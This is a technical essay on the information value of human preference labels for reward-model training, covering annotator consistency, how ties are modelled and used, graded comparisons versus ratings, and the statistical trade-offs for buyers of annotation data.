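Consistency doesn't establish that an annotator is right, or even that the annotator answered the intended question. An expert who overlooks the same flaw every time will pass every repeat test. So will someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", even though a colleague who reads it as "practical" is judging something different. Saravanan and colleagues likewise warn that stable disagreement may come from different readings of the task instead of different values.

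### More time and discussion

More reading time should help annotators when the difference between two responses is hard to spot, and do little when the responses are close in quality. The available evidence can't confirm this because annotators chose their own pace. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word) and switched between the responses more often. Annotators who agreed, though, were more likely to return to a passage at least once. Hard pairs probably cause both slow reading and disagreement, so these figures don't show that slow reading makes labels worse.

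*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking AI-generated annotations and found mixed results on time and accuracy. In one analysis, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In another, people who took longer were more accurate overall but also wrongly changed more annotations that had been right. A buyer could get clearer evidence by randomly giving some annotators more time, or a list of facts to check, and seeing whether their picks move away from an even split.

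There is better evidence for having graders discuss their disagreements. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic eye disease, first separately and then together. Measured against their final consensus, each specialist alone caught between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases. The majority vote caught 88.1%, and the rest were found only through discussion. Many initial disagreements came from dust spots that resembled disease or from vague boundaries between grades. The specialists resolved the boundary disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions, so part of the improvement came from adopting a common rule rather than from noticing something new.

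When annotators review their differing labels, they often find little real disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators gave exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and identified answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from interpretations that each side accepted as reasonable. Differing labels are less likely to be compatible when annotators must choose between two answers, but two physicians who choose differently may still find that one was judging accuracy and the other clarity.

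Krause and colleagues' specialists discussed an image only if their grades differed. If all three missed the same sign of disease and gave the same grade, that grade entered the reference standard without discussion. The 88.1% is close to what independent misses would produce (87% to 89%), but it doesn't rule out shared errors, because unanimous misses were not counted. A buyer who reviews only split pairs has the same problem. Finding shared errors requires either sending some unanimous pairs to a fresh expert with time and reference material, or planting known flaws in a few answers and counting how many annotators still prefer those answers.

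## What ties do to the signal

An annotator who compares two answers may not prefer either. Some labelling tools let the annotator record a tie, and others require a choice. A buyer of the labels needs to know whether the tool allowed ties and, if it did, what the annotators meant by them.

### What a tie can mean

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) says ties occur either because the items don't differ in quality or because the judge can't perceive the difference. Two answers that recommend the same drug for the same number of days are equal in quality. If one of them also gives a dose that is unsafe for patients with kidney disease, a physician who misses the problem will still call a tie.

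A physician may also see clear differences between two answers but still have no preference. Answer A may be safer and answer B easier to follow, or both may be dangerous.

A buyer who sees only "tie" can't tell these cases apart, but a reward model should score them differently. Equal answers should get similar scores, and the answer with the unsafe dose should score much lower than the other. If both answers are dangerous, both should score low, which the model can't learn from a comparison alone.

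Extra options can recover some of this. Voters on Chatbot Arena can choose "both are bad", and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. If the remaining votes split evenly, a label that merges these two options holds up to 1.58 bits, and one that separates them holds up to 1.94. The extra 0.36 bits indicate whether the answers met the voter's standard, and the paper argues that voters' standards have been rising.

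*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) also gave annotators a fourth option, "both bad / cannot judge". That option still combines pairs in which both answers are wrong with pairs the annotator couldn't assess.

When two answers tie because they are good in different ways, the tie alone doesn't show which is better on which criterion, so the buyer needs a separate judgment on each. *EditReward* (2025), which concerns edited images, uses scores on each criterion to find tied pairs where one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better. It turns each tie into two training labels, one favoring each image.

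### Forcing, discarding or recording

Suppose physicians see no difference in 31% of pairs, the tie rate in the 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons that Xing analysed, and prefer A and B equally often in the rest. The table shows how much a buyer learns from each judgment about whether the physician thought A was better, thought B was better, or saw no difference.

| Design | What the buyer receives | Bits per judgment |
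|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | A pick every time, but 31% are coin flips | 0.69 |
| Discard ties | A pick from 69% of judgments | 0.69 |
| Record ties | "A", "B" or "tie" every time | 1.58 |

A forced label has one bit of entropy, but on average 0.31 bits of it come from coin flips on ties. Discarding ties leaves one bit from each of the other 69% of judgments, or 0.69 bits per judgment on average. Recording ties adds 0.89 bits about whether the physician saw a difference, but nothing about which answer is better. The total is then almost exactly log₂(3) = 1.58 bits, the maximum for three outcomes.

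Forcing a choice and discarding ties give the same number of bits in the table, but forcing is worse for measuring a small preference. Suppose the physicians who see a difference split 55–45 in favor of B. A buyer who discards ties needs about 580 judgments to get the 400 picks that a 55–45 split requires. If the tool forces a choice and the would-be ties become coin flips, B's recorded share is only 53.45%, and the buyer needs about 840 judgments.

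Forcing a choice can still help if it makes annotators look harder. In this example, forcing a choice beats discarding ties if the physicians who would have called a tie pick B at least 52.3% of the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings. It gave annotators no tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers and encourage attention to minor differences, though they could still mark both responses as invalid.

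Wang and colleagues report that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the final preference label still favored one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is weak evidence that annotators could see a difference, because the final label averaged the three most similar of three to five judgments. If people chose at random between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other, three of them would all agree 25% of the time, and in a group of five, at least three would always agree.

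Better evidence comes from an AI judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores, so many pairs tied. GPT-5 then directly compared 3,662 of the tied pairs, each with a known better answer. It picked a side 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time, which gives about 0.25 bits per pair. Most of those ties came from the coarse scores.

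People seem less able to find a real preference when the difference between replies is slight. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants were often inconsistent about replies they had called slightly better, even though they could have answered "about the same". People who would have called a tie are probably even less consistent.

### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes. Rao and Kupper extended it to ties in 1967, and Davidson did so differently in 1970. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives both sets of formulas. Here π_A and π_B are the worths of the two answers, so the quality gap is log(π_A/π_B).

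Rao and Kupper's model is

P(A) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B),

P(B) = π_B / (π_B + θπ_A),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π_Aπ_B / [(π_A + θπ_B)(π_B + θπ_A)].

The annotator perceives the quality gap plus random noise, and names a winner only if the perceived gap is larger than log θ, where the tie parameter θ is at least 1. When θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's model is

P(A) = π_A / D, P(B) = π_B / D, P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / D,

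where D = π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B).

The parameter ν ≥ 0 sets how readily annotators call ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as two steps. The annotator first decides whether to call a tie and, if not, picks a side by the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule. The odds of A over B therefore stay at π_A/π_B. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Davidson wanted this property and that Rao and Kupper's model lacks it.

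To compare the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, suppose that annotators declare a tie on 31% of pairs in which the two answers are exactly equal. This requires θ = 1.90 in the Rao-Kupper model, which gives a threshold log θ of 0.64, and ν = 0.90 in the Davidson model.

| Quality gap in favor of A | Rao–Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5% / 31.0% / 34.5% | 34.5% / 31.0% / 34.5% |
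| 0.2 | 39.2% / 30.7% / 30.1% | 38.0% / 30.9% / 31.1% |
| 2 | 79.6% / 13.8% / 6.7% | 68.2% / 22.6% / 9.2% |

Increasing the gap from 0 to 0.2 hardly changes the tie rate, so ties are almost useless for measuring a small gap. They are more useful for distinguishing small gaps from large ones. A tie is 2.2 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2 under Rao and Kupper's model, but only 1.4 times as likely under Davidson's.

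The effect of discarding ties also depends on the model. At a gap of 0.2, A gets 55.0% of the picks under Davidson's model, the same as when ties aren't allowed, but 56.5% under Rao and Kupper's, because its threshold removes the vaguest impressions, which are the least reliable. If annotators must name whichever answer seems even slightly better, it takes about 400 judgments to put A's lead two standard errors from an even split. If they can declare ties and the ties are discarded, it takes about 340 judgments, including the ties, under Rao and Kupper's model and about 580 under Davidson's.

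Many leaderboards simply count a tie as half a win for each side. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this breaks the two-outcome model's assumptions but can work well for estimating strengths. Counting ties this way can also overstate how many extra judgments they require. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), counting ties as half-wins instead of dropping them reduced a typical small margin between chatbots from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the estimated number of judgments needed to detect it from 186 to 300.

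That drop in the margin implies a tie rate of about 21%, so collecting 186 picks would take about 235 judgments. Half-votes also vary less than full votes, which reduces the 300 to about 235 as well. For a close pair, counting ties as half-votes gives nearly the same evidence about which side leads as dropping them.

### How often annotators call ties

Annotators differ in how much better an answer must be before they name it the winner. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had annotators compare 120 pairs of AI answers. The five annotators whose judgments they kept called ties 23% of the time. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Much of what looks like disagreement about quality may therefore come from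 different thresholds for calling a tie.

Experts' tie rates also vary widely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists made 45,900 comparisons of Chinese paintings, with individual tie rates from 0 to 25.7%. A specialist who never ties can supply at most 1 bit per judgment, while one who ties 25.7% of the time could supply up to 1.57 bits. Yet the specialists who called more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, and the researchers suspect that excessive ties hid real differences in quality. Part of the lower agreement may also arise because ties leave less evidence for ordering the paintings.

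Ties in HelpSteer2's preference data arose differently, because annotators had no tie option. The researchers averaged three judgments on a scale from −3 to 3, rounded the result, and treated zero as no preference. They had already removed pairs whose judgments differed by more than two points, so a zero could come only from "slightly better" votes in opposite directions, usually two against one. About 22% of pairs scored zero, and the researchers excluded them from training.

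If annotators were equally likely to err on every pair, a two-to-one verdict would be as reliable as a single label, and excluding pairs with such verdicts would waste usable evidence. But excluding them would lose little information if the annotators were guessing between close answers.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), this exclusion reduced HelpSteer2 from 8,677 to 6,766 training records, a loss of 22%, and the newer HelpSteer3 from 38,459 to 36,299, a loss of about 6%. The lower rate doesn't show that HelpSteer3's answers differed more in quality. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found that annotators from one supplier tended to give strong preferences and those from another gave more hedged ones. They suggest that the suppliers' training or the difficulty of the prompts could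 explain this.

### Equal answers or easy questions

Both tie formulas treat a tie as evidence that the two items are close in quality. Leaderboards rely on the same assumption when they move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of votes collected through Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of votes were draws.

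Turning off the rating updates for draws improved accuracy in predicting each new vote by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the votes being predicted still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The difference between the two competing models' own ratings hardly mattered. Draws were less likely only in the tenth of votes where it was largest, and only by 4% to 11%. At a draw rate of 35%, knowing whether a vote was a draw would give less than 0.001 bits about which tenth the pair belonged to.

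These results concern models, and a tie may still be accurate about the answers. A strong model and a weak one can both name the right capital city, which makes their answers equally good. A buyer training a reward model can reasonably give those answers equal scores, but a buyer ranking the models should not move them closer together because of the tie.

Other studies do find more ties between similar models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that ties were concentrated among closely matched models, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds more ties between related ones, such as two releases of the same model line. The first result compares average tie rates for pairs of models with at least 200 picks each. Averaging removes much of the variation between questions, so a tendency that is nearly invisible in single votes can become clear.

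A better formula would let the tie rate depend on more than the gap in strength. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) makes it depend on the competitors' average strength as well. For AI answers, question difficulty is an obvious addition, and Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems account for it.

### Training on tied pairs

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested how many tied pairs a reward model can tolerate in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024). They trained models of 1 and 2 billion parameters on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Each tie had a target of 0.5, halfway between a win for one answer and a win for the other, which pushes the two answers' scores together. The labels came from a larger reward model rather than human annotators.

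| Share of tied pairs | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Replacing some ordinary labels with ties slightly improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Results on RewardBench were mixed, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

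With 75% ties, the models had only 8,192 ordinary labels and still did about as well as with 32,768. The ties may have helped, or 8,192 labels may have been enough. Training on those 8,192 pairs alone would show whether the ties helped.

Simulated ties are also better evidence of a small gap than human ones. In the paper's scheme for three-way labels, the average label has to match the larger model's predicted probability. If that model gives A a 55% chance of winning, 90% of the labels are ties, compared with only 10% if it gives A a 95% chance. Human draws on Chatbot Arena depend far less on how close the competitors are.

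*RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens in simple puzzles. It used simulated ties, each between two predictions with identical errors. Including these ties with a target of 0.5 gave no consistent advantage over leaving them out.

Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the Rao–Kupper formula, because it only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences, not how often they call ties. Giving ties a target of 0.5 is simpler, but it is correct only if the answers are about equally good. If a physician calls a tie after missing an unsafe dose, that target trains the reward model to score the unsafe answer as highly as the safe one, an error that discarding the tie would at least avoid.

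## What graded comparisons and ratings add

A tie option gives the annotator a third choice, and a buyer can also ask how strong the preference is. In a graded comparison, the physician reports that B is "slightly better" or "much better" than A. In a rating, the physician scores each answer separately on a fixed scale. A judgment with five levels can carry at most log₂(5) = 2.32 bits, and one with seven levels at most log₂(7) = 2.81 bits, but real judgments carry far less information about the quality of an answer.

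### Why the ceiling is out of reach

Some of the loss occurs because annotators seldom use certain levels. The final preference labels in HelpSteer2 run from −3 to 3, and the distribution that Wang and colleagues published implies an entropy of about 2.73 bits, so uneven use reduces the information by less than 0.1 bits. The loss can be larger for ratings. In the study of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues, one of the 15 specialists gave the lowest or highest of five scores 81% of the time, so each of that person's ratings can carry at most 1.81 bits.

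People also attach different meanings to the same score. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they had all seen reference paintings for the score levels and could look at them again while rating. A 3 was therefore above average for the strictest specialist and below average for the most lenient. Part of the range may come from the paintings, since each of the three panels judged a different category. A buyer who knows who gave each score can correct for personal scoring habits, but only with several ratings from each person.

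Random error removes the most information from ratings. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which listeners identified tones from larger and larger sets. The information levelled off at about 2.5 bits per judgment, which is what a listener would give by identifying about six tones perfectly. Adding more tones after that led to more mistakes. If quality judgments have a similar limit, most of the detail in a 100-point scale, which can hold 6.64 bits, would be noise.

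Miller noted that people can take in more information when things differ in several ways. This favors scoring accuracy and clarity separately over using a finer scale for overall quality. He also listed the seven-point rating scale as one of many places where the number seven appears, but he suspected the pattern was a coincidence.

Tones are an easy case, because each has a correct name. For expert judgments, agreement gives a rough estimate. Suppose each label is a shared assessment plus a personal error, both following bell curves. If two annotators' labels have a correlation of r, one label carries

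½ · log₂(1/(1 − r))

bits about the shared assessment. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for their raw graded preferences. This version of kappa penalizes large disagreements more heavily and behaves much like a correlation, so each label carried about 0.48 bits. For the paintings, the average rank correlation between two specialists' ratings was 0.62, which gives about 0.70 bits.

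Wang and colleagues raised the kappa to 0.843 by filtering out dissimilar judgments, as described earlier. Selecting judgments because they agree raises the kappa without making any single judgment more informative.

### Thresholds on the quality gap

The Bradley–Terry model has no response categories for "slightly better" or "much better". Statisticians extend it with ordered thresholds, as Rao and Kupper did for ties. Khorasani and colleagues set out the general form.

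1. The annotator perceives the quality gap g plus random noise.
2. Thresholds c₁ < c₂ < c₃ and so on divide the range of perceived gaps into levels.
3. The annotator reports the level that contains the perceived gap. With logistic noise, the chance of the level between c₁ and c₂ is σ(c₂ − g) − σ(c₁ − g), and the same rule gives the others.

Suppose annotators say "slightly better" when they perceive a gap of up to 1, "better" from 1 to 2, and "much better" beyond 2. Either response can be the better one and ties aren't allowed, so the scale has six levels. The table compares these labels with simple two-way choices from the same annotators.

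| Quality gap | Fisher information, pick | Fisher information, six levels | Picks for a standard error of 0.25 | Six-level labels for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 64 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 81 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 152 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 906 | 152 |

Grading the strength of a preference adds little when the two answers are nearly equal, because the pick alone already provides most of the evidence about the gap between them. It helps much more when one answer is far better, since almost every pick then goes the same way and only the strength still varies.

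A strength rating also gives a little more evidence about which answer is better. If the buyer knows the gap is 2 but not which answer is ahead, a pick carries 0.47 bits about that and a six-level label carries 0.55. A "much better" label would be right about which answer is better 97% of the time, a "better" label 89% and a "slightly better" label 68%.

Graded labels add more information about the size of the gap. If a gap of 1 and a gap of 4 are equally likely, and so are the two directions, a single pick gives no information about the size, while a six-level label gives 0.27 bits. Grading also helps with the problem Zhao, Dai and Awasthi raised about error-free annotators. In their example, people prefer A to C whether C is worth 0.9 or 0.1. A graded comparison could distinguish the two cases, because A would be slightly better in one and much better in the other.

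The same model gives a rough estimate of how much information preference strength added in HelpSteer2. If annotators' graded labels have a correlation of 0.49, a plain pick would provide about 0.29 bits about the gap and a graded label about 0.48 bits, so strength would add about 0.2 bits per judgment.

### The argument that finer labels reduce variance

Liu and colleagues start from the share of people who would prefer A to B. Suppose that share is 70%, and a developer trains a reward model on labels of 1 for "A is better", 0 for "B is better", and values in between for weaker preferences.

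| Possible labels | How an average of 0.7 arises | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 in 70% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 in 40% of cases, otherwise 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 in two-thirds of cases, otherwise 0.5 | 0.02 |

All three kinds of label have the same average, and the usual training loss changes in proportion to the label, so with unlimited data they would train the same model. With limited data, labels that vary less around that average give the model less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that labels with intermediate levels are never worse than binary ones on a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

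The proof assumes that the average label equals the share of people who prefer A. To satisfy this assumption, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. But how strongly people prefer an answer is different from how many people prefer it. Suppose B differs from A only in correcting a misspelled drug name. Every physician might prefer B but call it only slightly better. The labels would then average 0.75 for B, when the true share is 100%.

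Their experiment satisfied the assumption by design, because a 27-billion-parameter reward model simulated the labels, as in their test of ties. They trained smaller models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, whose pairs came from outside the training data.

| Labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
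| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

For the Llama model, adding a third level produced 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained by going from binary labels to five levels. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy rose by less than half a point. These results show how much finer labels can help when annotators know how the population would vote and report it without bias. Physicians don't know how their colleagues would vote, or whether their own "slightly" means the same as a colleague's.

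### Training on human strength labels

Developers don't always use the preference strengths they collect. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's Llama team collected four degrees of preference, but treated the top two as equal when training Llama 3 and discarded the rest.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* describes reward models trained on the human labels in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The method learns the thresholds between grades of preference from the data, so nobody has to set in advance how much more "much better" means than "slightly better". On RewardBench, a model trained this way on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors, compared with 433 for one trained only on the direction of each preference. On the pairs each model got wrong, the average gap between the two responses' scores was also 87% smaller for the first model. That figure is harder to interpret, because reward scores have no fixed unit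 and the method penalizes large thresholds, which can shrink the whole scale.

The same model could predict the strength of a preference only roughly. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Based on how often each level occurs in HelpSteer2, always predicting "no preference" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time.

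Learned thresholds often did no better than simpler methods. The version with equal thresholds in both directions had the highest average RewardBench score in three of six combinations of dataset and base model. In the other three, a fixed rule for using preference strength scored higher.

The researchers also moved labels by one level to imitate annotators with different personal scales. Even when they changed every label, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. A consistent shift does little damage because the learned thresholds can move with it, but they can't compensate for random labels, which steadily lowered accuracy in the earlier test.

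Another way to handle personal scales is to use preference strength only for ranking. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to give larger score differences to the stronger preferences within a group, such as all the labels from one person. The method then needs each annotator's "clearly better" to mean a stronger preference than their "slightly better", but it makes no assumption about how much stronger.

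They tested the method on MultiPref, where four people labelled each pair. Using annotators' stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by only 0.6 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. That difference could easily be chance. Measuring strength by agreement among the four annotators instead raised accuracy by 3.0 points. The larger gain depends on having four judgments per pair, so it is evidence for storing the vote count rather than for adding levels to one person's label.

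This test put stated strength at a disadvantage because MultiPref has only two degrees, "slight" and "clear", and the method can rank two labels only if their degrees differ. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried response time, which performed poorly, possibly because annotators spent part of that time filling in other fields.

### Whether strong preferences are more reproducible

If the strength of a preference carries information about its direction, other annotators should agree with strong preferences more often than weak ones. Khorasani and colleagues checked this in HelpSteer3 by withholding one annotator's label at a time, counting only cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the direction. The withheld annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average preference was weak, and in all 3,929 votes when it was moderate or strong.

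That perfect record probably reflects how the dataset was cleaned more than how the annotators behaved. If HelpSteer3 went through HelpSteer2's filter, which allowed a spread of at most two points, it would contain no cases where two annotators said "better" and a third preferred the other answer, because even "slightly better" for the other side is three points away. The third annotator's disagreement would pass the filter only if the first two had both said "slightly better".

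The counts also overstate agreement. They are consistent with 2,467 pairs judged by three people each, with 2,349 unanimous and 118 split two to one. Each unanimous pair contributes three agreeing votes, but each split pair contributes only one disagreeing vote, because withholding either majority vote leaves two people who disagree, and the rule excludes such cases.

Khorasani and colleagues note that the audit doesn't show that the levels are evenly spaced and can't distinguish a larger quality gap from a less noisy judgment. A fairer test would use every judgment collected, before filtering for agreement.

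### When comparing beats scoring

People's ratings are not guaranteed to be at least as informative as their picks, even though two ratings imply a comparison, in which the higher score wins, and processing data cannot add information (a theorem called the data-processing inequality). *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) shows why the theorem does not settle the question for people.

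The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person to either give numbers or say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into picks between two items. Five of the tasks had known answers. The bits in the table were calculated on the assumption that errors were equally likely on every pair.

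| Task | Errors in direct picks | Errors in picks derived from numbers | Bits per direct pick | Bits per derived pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 0.34 | Under 0.01 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 0.03 | Under 0.01 |

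Even when derived from two numerical answers, a pick was less accurate than one direct pick. The theorem holds only if people compare items by privately scoring each one and reporting which score is higher, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't. For example, someone may know that one city is farther away than another without having any idea of either distance.

Numbers still contain information about size that the conversion discards. In a further test, Shah and colleagues estimated the actual quantities from five people's answers in each format. For distances, the squared error on a rescaled range was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with numbers. For spelling mistakes, the errors were about equal, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with numbers. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks.

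The choice therefore depends on how much noisier scoring is than comparing. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a given noise level and spread of quality, the error in both formats grows with the number of items and shrinks with the number of judgments in the same way, so neither number affects which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) contains an extended version of this result. But the original upper and lower limits on the error for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so a buyer can't use them to work out how much noisier scoring must be for comparing to be better.

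A comparison gives evidence about two outputs at once, but a rating gives direct evidence of how good one output is. For a large set of outputs paired at random, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate how noisy ratings must be before comparisons produce more precise scores per judgment. If all the outputs are close in quality, a rating's noise must exceed the noise on each output in a comparison by about 10%. If the typical gap is 2, the threshold rises to about 70%. A buyer can estimate both noise levels from a small sample with known answers, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

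### Fifteen art experts who did both

How well Mechanical Turk workers guess distances is a poor guide to how well specialists rate, since specialists may have a clear sense of what each score means. Zhao and colleagues had each specialist rate 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, the same specialists compared pairs of those paintings on the same qualities.

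Experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts produce the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each expert's ranking on one quality was based on 612 comparisons, versus only 50 ratings.

To equalize the number of judgments, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into outcomes on the same 612 pairs and compared agreement pair by pair. Kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. But all 612 converted outcomes came from 50 ratings, so the analysis equalized the number of outcomes rather than the number of judgments. The conversion also creates many ties. Even an expert who spread the 50 paintings evenly over five scores would give both paintings the same score in 18% of pairs.

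If there were only as many comparisons as ratings, the 50 comparisons would hold at most 79 bits, even with a tie option, and each painting would appear in only two of them. Fifty ratings hold up to 116 bits, and specifying a complete order of 50 paintings takes 214 bits. The specialists' comparisons could produce a better ranking because there were 12 times as many comparisons as ratings.

Other results in the study also favor ratings per judgment. One expert's 50 ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with the ranking from the whole panel's ratings. One expert's 612 comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from the panel's comparisons. Three experts' ratings, 150 judgments in all, reached 0.91, although three of five experts would be expected to resemble the full panel more than one does. A rating carried about 0.70 bits about a painting's position, while a comparison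 with a kappa of 0.373 carries roughly 0.3 bits about which of two paintings is better. These figures concern different unknowns, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

A direct comparison beat two ratings at ranking a pair of items, as it did in Shah's tasks. A buyer who needs to know which of two particular answers is better is better served by a comparison, but one who needs to place many answers on a scale will usually learn more from each rating than from each comparison.

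Ratings also supply a reference point that comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues fitted scores to the comparisons with two methods and tied both sets of scores to three to six paintings for each category and quality, chosen because the experts agreed on their ratings. The two sets differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with those paintings and 0.28 without them. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi had recommended a few direct scores for much the same reason.

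### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

In HelpSteer2, a dataset for AI training, annotators rated two responses to a prompt for helpfulness on a five-level scale and then chose among six degrees of preference. The final preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings, so the two formats gave largely the same information. Part of the agreement may come from annotators keeping their answers consistent, since they gave the ratings just before the preference.

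Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Direction, with strength as a required difference in scores | 91.5 |
| Direction, with strength as a training weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

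Giving strong preferences more weight in training added 1.2 points. Requiring a larger score difference for stronger preferences added nothing, so the value of a graded label depends on the training method as well as the annotator. The 0.3-point difference between ratings and weighted preferences means little, because sampling error on a test of 2,985 items is about half a point. Ratings also needed two judgments per pair, while preferences needed only one.

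### When to add a level

Adding a level to a rating scale can't reduce the information in a label if people judge as they did before, because whoever uses the labels can always merge the new level with its neighbor. A longer scale does harm when it changes how people judge, or when the training method takes the levels too literally. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, argues that forcing borderline cases into discrete scores adds noise. An annotator who wavers between 3 and 4 does make the scores less consistent. A model with learned thresholds can use that wavering as evidence that the video lies near the boundary, but a model trained to reproduce each score exactly will partly fit the noise.

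The value of a level also depends on where it falls on the scale. In the six-level example, a label on a nearly equal pair has a Fisher information of 0.32. Even an annotator who could report the perceived gap exactly would supply only 0.33, so splitting "slightly better" into "slightly" and "negligibly" better could add at most 4% on such pairs. Adding a level for perceived gaps above 4 would cut the labels needed to measure a gap of 4 from 152 to about 59. That level is worth having if the buyer needs to tell serious errors from ordinary ones and annotators can recognize the difference.

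A buyer can test a proposed level by having two experts label the same sample on the longer scale. The buyer calculates how much information one expert's labels give about the other's, then merges the new level with its neighbor and recalculates. If the figure hardly changes, the level adds little that a second expert can confirm. The sample has to be large, because more levels create more chance patterns. With six levels and 200 pairs, two experts who labeled at random would appear to share about 0.09 bits, nearly half of what strength seems to have added in HelpSteer2. With 2,000 pairs, this false signal falls to about 0.01 bits.

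## What a written judgment adds

A graded comparison reports how strong a preference is, and a written judgment can also give the reason for it. Suppose an employment lawyer compares two answers about how much notice an employer must give before closing an office. The lawyer picks B and adds a 50-word comment:

> B is better. A's third paragraph relies on a notice rule that the legislature repealed last year, so an employer who followed it could dismiss staff too early and face a lawsuit. Citing the current rule would fix the answer. The rest of A is clearer than B.

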